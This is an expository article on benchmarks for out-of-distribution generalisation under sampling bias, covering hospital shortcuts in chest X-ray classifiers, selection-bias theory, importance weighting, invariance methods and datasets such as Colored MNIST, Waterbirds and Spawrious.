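# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation under realistic sampling bias

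## How sampling bias misleads a learned model

A machine-learning model is trained on a sample of cases and then applied to a larger set, the target population. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the two, rather than a chance one. It can lead the model to learn a relationship that holds in the sample but fails outside it. A benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation tests for this failure, using training data, test data from a different distribution, and a score for comparing models. A realistic benchmark has to reproduce the kind of bias that ordinary data collection creates. Such bias is well documented in hospital X-rays.

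### A pneumonia detector trained at two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Labelling also widened the gap, because the software that processed the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia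 as a possibility.

The researchers trained a standard image-classification network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data, and on both together. They randomly split the patients at each hospital, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

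| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals taken separately. The higher pooled score can only come from comparisons between an image from one hospital and an image from the other. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, against about one in five of the pneumonia-free images. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861, as Zech and colleagues calculated.

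A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

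None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so the researchers ran an experiment to test it. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
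| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, the internal and external scores agree. As the rates move apart, the internal score rises and the Indiana score falls. This widening gap is good evidence that the network learned to recognise the hospital. It is less certain how much diagnostic skill the network lost, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last row). Pooling the hospitals in their natural proportions did not visibly reduce external performance. The jointly trained network had the best Indiana score of the three, 0.815, but its internal score of 0.931 misleadingly suggested that it would do much better.

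### The vocabulary, applied to the case

If the detector is meant for American hospitals in general, their patients are the target population, and two hospitals' archives are the sample. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a set of data drawn under one fixed set of conditions. The metal token is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training sample but not reliably in the target population. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the target population. If the detector only ever saw NIH and Mount Sinai patients in the original proportions, the token would remain a reliable predictor, though a medically useless one.

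X is the input (here the image) and Y is the output (pneumonia or not). Sampling bias makes their joint distribution P(X, Y) differ between the sample and the population, and the standard terms describe which part of the distribution differs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X), the chance of each output given the input, stays the same. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of predicting a tumour's volume from a scan. If researchers throw out noisy scans, the mix of images changes, but a given image still implies the same volume. If patients who received little contrast agent are less likely to enter the dataset, the same image implies a different volume in the sample than in the population. This change in P(Y | X) is called concept shift. Mount Sinai's liberal labelling also causes concept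 shift, because an ambiguous X-ray could count as pneumonia there but not in Indiana.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each outcome, while P(X | Y), the appearance of each outcome, stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call it prevalence shift. It overlaps with concept shift because a change in P(Y) can also change P(Y | X). Suppose a shadow on the lung is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with that shadow has pneumonia is about 72% where the base rate is 34.2%, but about 5% where it is 1.0%. Real selection rarely produces only one type of shift. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) point out that the procedure for choosing records in *INCONVENIENT*, their benchmark built on deliberately unrepresentative training sets,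 causes covariate, label and concept shift all at once.

Ordinary training has no defence against any of this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks, from a family of candidate functions, the function f with the smallest average error on the training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of examples and L is a loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth. The expected loss over the target population is what matters in use, and R̂(f) is a reasonable estimate of it only if the examples came from that population. The formula does not distinguish a lung shadow from a metal token, so if the token lowers the average error, ERM will favour a function that uses it.

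An average can also hide which groups of patients a model misclassifies. The crude rule that calls every Mount Sinai patient sick and every NIH patient healthy would be right on about 81% of the pooled test images, but it would miss every pneumonia case at NIH and give every healthy Mount Sinai patient a false alarm. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. The evaluator divides the test cases into groups by label and spurious feature (here, sick or healthy at one hospital or the other), computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest, which is zero for this rule.

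In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to four public chest X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. They trained a network on one hospital, then on that hospital plus a second, and tested both versions on both hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the settings, even though it made the training data more like the test data. The errors suggest that the network relied on the hospital cue. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose on cases where guessing from the hospital would give the right answer and fell on cases where it would give the wrong one. Adding data from a new source therefore does not always help, and AUC within each hospital would not have revealed this trade-off.

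### Why a random held-out test misses the bias

Testing a model on held-out data works well for detecting overfitting, where the model memorises quirks of individual training examples. It doesn't detect sampling bias, because a random split leaves the same bias in both the training and test sets. The process that produced a 34.2% pneumonia rate and a particular metal token in the Mount Sinai training images also produced them in the test images. Dockès and colleagues explain that when training and test examples are drawn uniformly from one sample, there is no shift between them to detect. Cross-validation has the same limitation, because it repeats the split several times within that sample and averages the results.

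A larger test set does not help either. The held-out average converges on the expected error in the population that the selection process favours, which can be far from the error in the target population. Zech and colleagues had 30,450 pooled test images and therefore a narrow confidence interval, 0.927 to 0.936, yet the Indiana result fell well outside it. The interval accounts for random sampling within two hospitals but not for the choice of those hospitals.

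The held-out data can worsen the problem when researchers use them to choose between models. In the pneumonia study, training stopped once performance on the tuning images no longer improved, but a model could score better on those images by recognising the hospital, just as it could on the training images.

Testing on data from somewhere else is the obvious remedy and a better test, but the results are harder to interpret than they seem. Dockès and colleagues warn that independent datasets may share a recruitment bias. If severely ill patients are difficult to enrol, they will be missing from every dataset. Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH images and tested it at two outside sites. On the findings each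 site shared with NIH, AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is consistent with cleaner test labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels while software had extracted the NIH ones from reports. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a chest X-ray competition, every entry also scored higher on the outside images than on the internal ones. The write-up cautions against attributing this to the change of hospital, because the two test sets also differed in their labels and image characteristics.

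Two studies with conflicting results show how much the construction of the test matters. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also trained networks on the NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford. Their AUCs ranged from 0.484 to 0.538, close to guessing, whereas Chapagai and colleagues reported 0.824. The two teams used different findings, different selections of images and different labels, which Rafferty and Rajan took from reports and Chapagai and colleagues took from agreement among radiologists. The move to Stanford alone is therefore unlikely to explain both results. Attributing a shortfall in an external score to biased sampling requires a reference point, ideally a model trained on representative data and tested on the same cases.

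### Predicting under shift, noticing it, and adapting to it

OOD generalisation means predicting well on shifted data, whereas OOD detection means flagging that the data have shifted. A system can be excellent at detection and still predict badly. The network that named the hospital almost perfectly was in effect a detector of X-rays from other hospitals, but it could not diagnose anything. Detecting a shift also doesn't show whether the shift does harm. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps of the image regions their networks relied on changed between hospitals, but the direction of the change depended on the network and the medical finding, so the change alone did not show whether the decisions had become less reliable. Training a network not to recognise the hospital does not guarantee generalisation either. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray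 Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), such training made the hospital harder to identify from the network's internal features, and this improved diagnosis under some shifts but not reliably.

Domain adaptation is a different problem again, because the learner also gets data from the target population. These data may be labelled or unlabelled, and even unlabelled inputs can be enough to reweight the training sample under covariate shift. In the setting of Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, the learner has only the biased sample, with no examples from the target population and no description of the bias. Someone who has only a convenience sample (data collected because they were cheap or easy to reach) is in the same position. A benchmark has to specify in advance whether methods may use target data, since those that do should not be compared with those that don't without saying so.

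### Artificial or real bias

Benchmark designers must also decide where the bias comes from. They can create it artificially, as in Waterbirds, an image test whose makers altered the backgrounds behind the birds. They then know exactly what the misleading feature is and can adjust its strength, but the bias may not resemble any that arises when people collect data. *Wilds* (2020) instead brings together ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, because robustness to a synthetic shift does not necessarily carry over to a real one.

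Real bias has the opposite drawback, because often nobody knows what it consists of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays, and that pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). They discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. A benchmark made from Mount Sinai data alone would have contained this shortcut without its makers knowing.

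The researchers' five engineered patient sets combine real images with a sampling rule they wrote themselves. They imposed imbalances of roughly 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, which lie on either side of the natural ratio of about 28 to 1 between Mount Sinai and NIH.

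## Stating the target population and how the sample was selected

A benchmark for sampling bias starts with a description of the target population and of how some of its cases entered the training sample. The population should be defined precisely enough that someone could, in principle, draw a random sample from it. "Every adult chest X-ray taken in an American hospital in 2025" meets this standard, while "chest X-rays" is too vague.

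Each case in the population has a selection indicator S, which is 1 if the case enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The learner is trained only on cases with S = 1. The selection mechanism is P(S = 1 | x, y), the probability that a case with input x and label y enters the sample. How much harm selection does, and whether it can be corrected, depends on whether this probability varies with x, y, or both.

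### What selection can depend on

Economists worked on this problem before machine-learning researchers did. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which the journal *Econometrica* published in 1979, considered the wages of women. A wage is on record only for a woman who works, and her decision to work may be related to what she could earn. He wrote one equation for the wage and one for the inclination to work:

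wage = X₁β₁ + U₁

inclination to work = X₂β₂ + U₂

X₁ and X₂ are recorded characteristics, the βs are coefficients, and the Us are unrecorded influences. The data include a wage only when the inclination to work is above zero, so the average wage among working women is X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂). If the unrecorded influences on wages and on working are independent, the extra term is zero and selection only makes the sample smaller. Otherwise the term generally varies with X₂, and a regression that omits it attributes its effect to other variables. For example, having children may affect whether a woman works but not what employers would pay her, yet it can appear to lower wages in a sample of workers.

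Heckman corrected for this by estimating each woman's probability of working, using it to calculate the missing term on the assumption that U₁ and U₂ are jointly normal, and adding that term to the wage regression. The first step requires data on women who do not work. Heckman called a sample censored if it allows this estimate and truncated if it does not. A convenience sample is usually truncated, because nobody recorded the cases left out of it.

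Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the problem for classifiers and separated four possibilities. Bayes' rule shows what each does to a yes-or-no label:

odds of Y = 1 given x, in the sample = odds of Y = 1 given x, in the population × P(S = 1 | x, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, Y = 0)

| S depends on | Final ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | 1 | A random sample |
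| Inputs only | 1 | Covariate shift: P(Y \| X) survives |
| Label only | The same for every x | Label shift: all the odds move by one factor |
| Both | Can differ from one x to another | Concept shift: the sample can show almost any relationship |

The phrase "sample selection bias" does not identify which row applies. Zadrozny used it for selection on inputs only, which she considered the most important case in practice. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also defines it through P(S | x), which omits the label. To make selection depend on inputs only, Zadrozny advised including every variable that affects selection among the model's inputs. A model that predicts a treatment's side effects should therefore receive all the patient information that doctors used to decide whom to treat, even if it has no direct bearing on side effects. This is feasible only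 if someone recorded that information.

Selection on inputs is the mildest form of bias, but it can still make a classifier less accurate. In an experiment on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set, and tested on the original mix of ages. The disadvantage of biased training shrank as the training set grew for logistic regression, which models P(Y | X) directly, but not for a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes. Naive Bayes, which models the features as independent given the label, made more errors as the biased training set grew.

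Her argument that logistic regression is unaffected by selection on inputs in large samples depends on the model having the right form. If the true relationship is curved and the model can fit only a straight line, the best line depends on where the training examples lie, so selection on inputs changes it. Her synthetic demonstration could not show this because she generated the labels from a logistic curve.

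### When weighting recovers the population

If the selection probabilities are known, a learner can undo the bias by counting each sampled case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This is importance weighting, with the weight

w(x, y) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)

The expected weighted loss in the sample then equals the expected loss R(f) in the population:

E[w(X, Y) L(Y, f(X)) | S = 1]

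= Σ P(x, y | S = 1) × w(x, y) × L(y, f(x))

= Σ [P(S = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(S = 1)] × [P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, y)] × L(y, f(x))

= Σ P(x, y) L(y, f(x)) = R(f)

The second step uses Bayes' rule, and the third cancels the selection probabilities. Zadrozny proved the result for selection based on inputs. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues proved it for selection based on both inputs and label in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008). Label-dependent selection can therefore be corrected when its probabilities are known.

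The cancellation requires P(S = 1 | x, y) to be above zero for every case that occurs in the population. If severely ill patients never enrol, no weighting of the enrolled patients can represent them, and the weighted average describes only the people who could have enrolled. Some benchmarks break this condition by design. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, for example, build their biased training sets by ranking records and keeping those at the top, so the rest have no chance of selection.

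Test scores need the same correction as training. Even if selection on inputs did not harm the model, a biased test set gives a misleading score, because the score is an average over all inputs. Zadrozny illustrated the problem with averages using records of charity donors, whose mean donation was 15.62. She kept donors in the lower half of the income scale with probability 0.3 and those in the upper half with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 repeated draws, the plain average of the selected donations was consistently too high. The weighted average centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more from draw to draw.

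In that example she knew the probabilities because she had set them. When they are unknown but selection depends only on inputs, one can estimate them using unlabelled data from the population. Cortes and colleagues describe counting how often each input appears in the training sample and in a larger unlabelled sample that includes the training inputs, then dividing the first count by the second to estimate P(S = 1 | x). Errors in these estimates affect the trained model. For a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression, Cortes and colleagues proved that wrong weights change the population error by at most a constant times the distance between the wrong and the right weights. Their bound on the constant falls as regularisation (the penalty on complex models) gets stronger. In other settings, it may not be possible to estimate weights at all, and *Statistical Learning from Biased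 Training Samples* (2019) notes that real selection is often far too complex for anyone to derive them explicitly.

### One sample, two populations

A small example shows that weighting works well when the weights are known, and that little can be learned from the sample when they are not. Population A has 1,000 records with one binary feature and one binary label. The two are independent, with 250 records in each combination. A collector keeps 90% of the records where feature and label agree and 10% of those where they differ. Population B also has 1,000 records, but feature and label agree in 90% of them, and the collector keeps a random half.

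| Feature, label | Population A | Share kept | Population B | Share kept | Sample from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 250 | 90% | 450 | 50% | 225 |
| 1, 1 | 250 | 90% | 450 | 50% | 225 |
| 0, 1 | 250 | 10% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 1, 0 | 250 | 10% | 50 | 50% | 25 |

In the sample of 500, the rule "predict that the label equals the feature" is right 90% of the time, and a random held-out split would give about the same accuracy. That accuracy also holds in population B, but in population A the rule does no better than chance.

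Suppose the collector discloses the keep rates for population A. The overall selection rate is 0.5, so each agreeing record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each disagreeing record a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted count in every cell is then 125 and the association disappears.

Reweighting makes estimates less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted records that would give a similarly precise average. Here it is 500² / 1,389 = 180. The 50 disagreeing records now carry half the total weight, so the estimates depend heavily on how many there are. Chance would typically move the count in each disagreeing cell by about five. With 30 records in the (1, 0) cell instead of 25, the weighted share of feature-1 records with label 1 would be 45%, and with 20 it would be 56%. If the collector had kept 99% of agreeing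 records and 1% of disagreeing ones, the sample would still have 500 records but the effective size would be about 20. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) gives the main weakness of reweighting as its large errors when data is finite and selection is strong, although it is correct with unlimited data.

Without the keep rates, no analysis of the 500 records can distinguish population A from population B, because both produce the same table. More records would not help. The sample could even come from a large population in which feature and label disagree 90% of the time, if the collector kept agreeing records 81 times as often as disagreeing ones. The sample fixes only the left-hand side of the odds formula above, and many combinations of population odds and selection ratio give the same product. Statisticians say that the population relationship is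 not identifiable from the sample.

### What a method is allowed to know

A method can do well on such a test only by luck, by a built-in preference that happens to suit the case, or by using information from outside the sample. A benchmark therefore has to specify what outside information it allows. For population A, some kinds of information are much more useful than others.

| Information allowed | What it achieves for population A |
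|---|---|
| Selection probabilities | Weights restore independence |
| Unlabelled records from the target population | Nothing: the feature equals 1 in half of the population and half of the sample |
| The share of each label in the population | Nothing: the label equals 1 in half of both |
| A second sample, with keep rates of 80% and 20% | Agreement falls from 90% to 80%, so the relationship is unstable, but the true figure of 50% stays hidden |
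| Prior knowledge that the feature is irrelevant | The model can ignore the feature |
| A small labelled reference sample | Agreement near 50% exposes the bias |

The failure of unlabelled data matters because many methods rely on them. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) notes that most algorithms for this problem assume a labelled, biased training set plus unlabelled cases from the unbiased target. In population A, the collector kept half of the records at each feature value, so the counting method would give every record the same weight and leave the false association intact.

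Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out a standard bound that locates the missing information:

target error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the training and target data, as far as the candidate classifiers can detect. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The term λ is the lowest sum of training and target error that any single candidate classifier can achieve, and estimating it generally requires target labels. For the rule "label equals feature", the training error is 0.1 and the discrepancy is zero in both populations. But λ is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 in population A and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in population B, and the learner has no way to tell which applies. Stavropoulos also warns that reweighting the training data to reduce the discrepancy can raise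 λ by an arbitrary amount, so a correction that makes the inputs match better may make the predictions worse.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues summarise earlier theory as showing that importance weighting can correct selection on X alone, whereas selection involving Y is not identifiable from the biased sample. However, correcting selection on X still requires known selection probabilities or unlabelled population data, and known probabilities can also correct selection on Y. Their benchmark provides neither the probabilities nor the population data, but it does allow prior knowledge. They left out image and audio data so that every feature would have a meaningful name, which might help a language model detect implausible relationships in the sample.

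### A fixed or a changing target population

One benchmark design keeps the target population fixed and biases only the training sample. The other draws training and test cases from different populations, such as different hospitals, countries or years. *Wilds* uses the second design, and most later benchmarks for tabular data follow it.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues object that the second design mixes the harm done by biased sampling with the difficulty of adapting to a new population. With a fixed target population, the designer can separate the two by training one model on a random sample of that population and another on a biased sample of the same size, then comparing their scores on the same cases. However, this design needs a representative dataset to begin with, and a dataset downloaded from a public repository may itself be a convenience sample.

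The best model can also differ between the two designs. Suppose a feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training sample and 70% of the target population. If that population is fixed, the ideal model still uses the feature, though with less confidence than the sample suggests, because 70% agreement is still better than guessing. If the model must also work in a population where the feature agrees only 30% of the time, relying on it there is worse than guessing, and a designer who wants steady performance would prefer a model that ignores it. Invariance methods, which penalise a model for behaving differently across training environments, aim for such steady performance. A fixed-target benchmark can correctly give them lower scores for discarding a useful feature.

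### Why no single invariance constraint fits every bias

Even with a changing target, the right kind of invariance depends on how the spurious feature became associated with the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their basic graph, hidden causal features determine the label, and the observed input reflects both those features and an attribute A, such as the background of a photograph. A model turns the input into an internal representation φ. This representation should behave like the causal features, so it should satisfy the same independence conditions.

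In practice, one common condition requires φ to be independent of A, and another requires this only among cases with the same label.

| How A relates to the label | Example in Kaur and colleagues | φ independent of A | φ independent of A, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hospital, in tissue slides for tumour detection | Correct | Correct |
| Causal: the label determines A | Background, in Waterbirds | Wrong | Correct |
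| Confounded: a common cause affects both | Demographic group, in comments labelled for toxicity | Correct | Wrong |
| Selected: both affect entry to the sample | A synthetic dataset | Wrong | Correct |

Selecting on both the attribute and the label creates an association between them in the sample. Since the causal features determine the label, they become associated with the attribute too. Forcing the representation φ to be independent of the attribute would then remove real information about the label. If 34% of one hospital's images show pneumonia and 1% of another's do, a representation with the same distribution at both hospitals cannot capture pneumonia accurately. Comparing representations across hospitals only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem.

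Under confounding, the reverse is true. The label has two sources, the causal features and the common cause. Among cases with the same label, evidence against one source makes the other more likely, so the causal features become associated with the attribute once the label is held constant. Since neither condition holds in every row, Kaur and colleagues conclude that no method based on a single fixed condition can work for every kind of shift. The result for selection requires a strong assumption, that either the causal features fully predict the label or any noise in the label is unrelated to whatever drives selection.

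Their experiments support the general point, though mostly for causal rather than selected attributes. In one, a network classified photographs of toys into five categories. Lighting was strongly correlated with the category in training and uncorrelated in the test. Accuracy was 65.5% with ordinary training, 72.7% when independence from lighting was required, 79.7% when it was required within each category, and 85.4% when it was required within each category and each training environment. The last step helped because the environments contained different toys, so the causal features varied between environments. The wrong conditions still beat ordinary training, but only with a well-chosen penalty, and accuracy fell below 40% with a heavier one.

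Kaur and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to study selection. One training environment included only records whose attribute and label added up to 4, and the other mostly followed the same rule. The test environment included only records whose attribute exceeded the label by 1. Because the test data are also a selected sample, they do not represent the unselected population. This is therefore a changing-target design, even though selection causes the bias.

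A designer usually cannot determine the type of relationship from the data alone. Kaur and colleagues give statistical tests that separate the types in their simplest graph, but once the causal features vary between environments, someone has to decide the type from knowledge of how the data arose. That judgement can be disputed. For example, Kaur and colleagues classify region as a confounded attribute in a collection of satellite images because nobody chose the images by their label, but they also say that some regions associated with particular labels are over-represented because data were easier to collect there. If ease of collection favoured particular combinations of region and label, that would be selection on both, which calls for the opposite constraint.

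## Adding an artificial spurious feature

Benchmark designers who create the spurious feature themselves know how it became associated with the label. They usually take an existing labelled dataset and add a feature that has nothing to do with the true class. They make the feature agree with the label in most of the training data, then break or reverse that agreement in the test data.

### Coloured digits

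Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The task is to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Each image goes through three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for a low digit and 1 for a high one.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
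3. Copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with probability p, and colour the digit red for 1 or green for 0.

The value of p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the final label in 80% of images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in all three. Step 2 makes shape the weaker predictor during training. When shape and colour indicate different labels, colour is more often right, so ERM produces a model that relies on colour.

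| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (in theory) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (in theory) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The greyscale network shows how well a model can do without the spurious feature. The reversal also exaggerates the damage, because the colour rule would have scored 50% if colour had merely become uninformative at test time.

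IRM, the method that the benchmark was meant to demonstrate, is an invariance method. In its practical form it minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the network's output, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, λ is the weight of the penalty, and w is a dummy multiplier on the output. The gradient is zero only if making the outputs more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. A network that follows colour cannot avoid the penalty in both environments, because it should be 80% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second. A network that follows shape can avoid it, because it should be 75% confident in both. The penalty weight was about 91,000, and *Fishr* (2021) reports that it came from a random search over 50 settings.

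*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of colour and shape, making colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one. This is the same problem in the abstract, yet IRM failed more visibly. IRM's success on the original therefore depended partly on how the network processes colour and shape.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) produced the correlation through biased selection, keeping an image with one probability if its colour matched its digit class and with another if it did not, much like the collector in population A. Colour and digit class are both visible in the image, so this is selection on inputs and causes only covariate shift. In the original, colour carries information about the flipped labels that shape lacks, and that relationship reverses at test, which is concept shift. The two versions can therefore require different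 methods even when their colour rates are the same.

### Waterbirds and GroupDRO

Waterbirds applies the same idea to photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) took photographs from a collection that includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

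The training set has 4,795 images. Only 56 show a waterbird on land, which implies roughly 180 landbirds on water, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In both splits, half the birds of each type appear on each background, because the skewed training proportions would have left too few rare cases to measure accuracy reliably. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds only because they were making the images themselves. They calculated average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set.

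They used the dataset to study GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. It replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[ L(y, f(x; θ)) | group g ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights always sum to 1. At each step it draws an example from some group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the network, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore come to dominate training. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for test images.

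This procedure can fail when a large network memorises the training set. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, including the highest, so GroupDRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared ordinary training with two ways of preventing memorisation, which were a strong penalty on large parameters and stopping after a single pass through the data.

| Training | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | GroupDRO: average | GroupDRO: worst group |
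|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation had opposite effects on the two methods. When ERM cannot fit every training image, it fits the rare group poorly, because 56 images barely affect the average loss. GroupDRO cannot neglect the rare group in this way, but that group still generalised worst, with training accuracy 15.4 points above test accuracy, against 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, helped compensate for this. The added term is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,500. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

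Sampling equally from all four groups, a simpler method than GroupDRO, achieved most of the improvement. In a wider search over settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for GroupDRO. Knowing which group each image belongs to accounts for about 24 points of GroupDRO's 28-point gain. A designer who pasted in the backgrounds knows the groups, but someone with a convenience sample may not.

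Rough knowledge of the spurious feature can still help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is rare among men. They withheld gender and defined groups by lipstick and four distractors, such as glasses and smiling. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and someone had to suspect a connection to choose it.

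### Generated backgrounds and borrowed styles

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) argued in *Spawrious* that Waterbirds had become too easy. Their replacement has 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They wrote a text template with slots for breed, location, fur, pose and time of day, and filled the slots at random. An image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, turned each text into a picture. Some pictures contained no dog, so a second model captioned each one, and the researchers kept only those whose captions included key words such as "dog".

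In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a generic background. In the easiest setting, bulldogs mostly stand in a desert and labradors on dirt, with some of each on a beach. The test swaps the two main backgrounds, so all the bulldogs stand on dirt and all the labradors in a desert.

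The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the easiest setting, one training environment has every bulldog on dirt and every dachshund in a jungle, and the other environment reverses them. Labradors and corgis alternate between snow and beach in the same way. When the training data are pooled, the background narrows the answer to two breeds. The test set swaps the backgrounds of the two pairs.

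Lynch and colleagues obtained these test accuracies from a small standard network, with guessing at 25%:

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| GroupDRO | 68.7% | 71.9% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| IRM | 71.3% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 42.4% | 44.5% |
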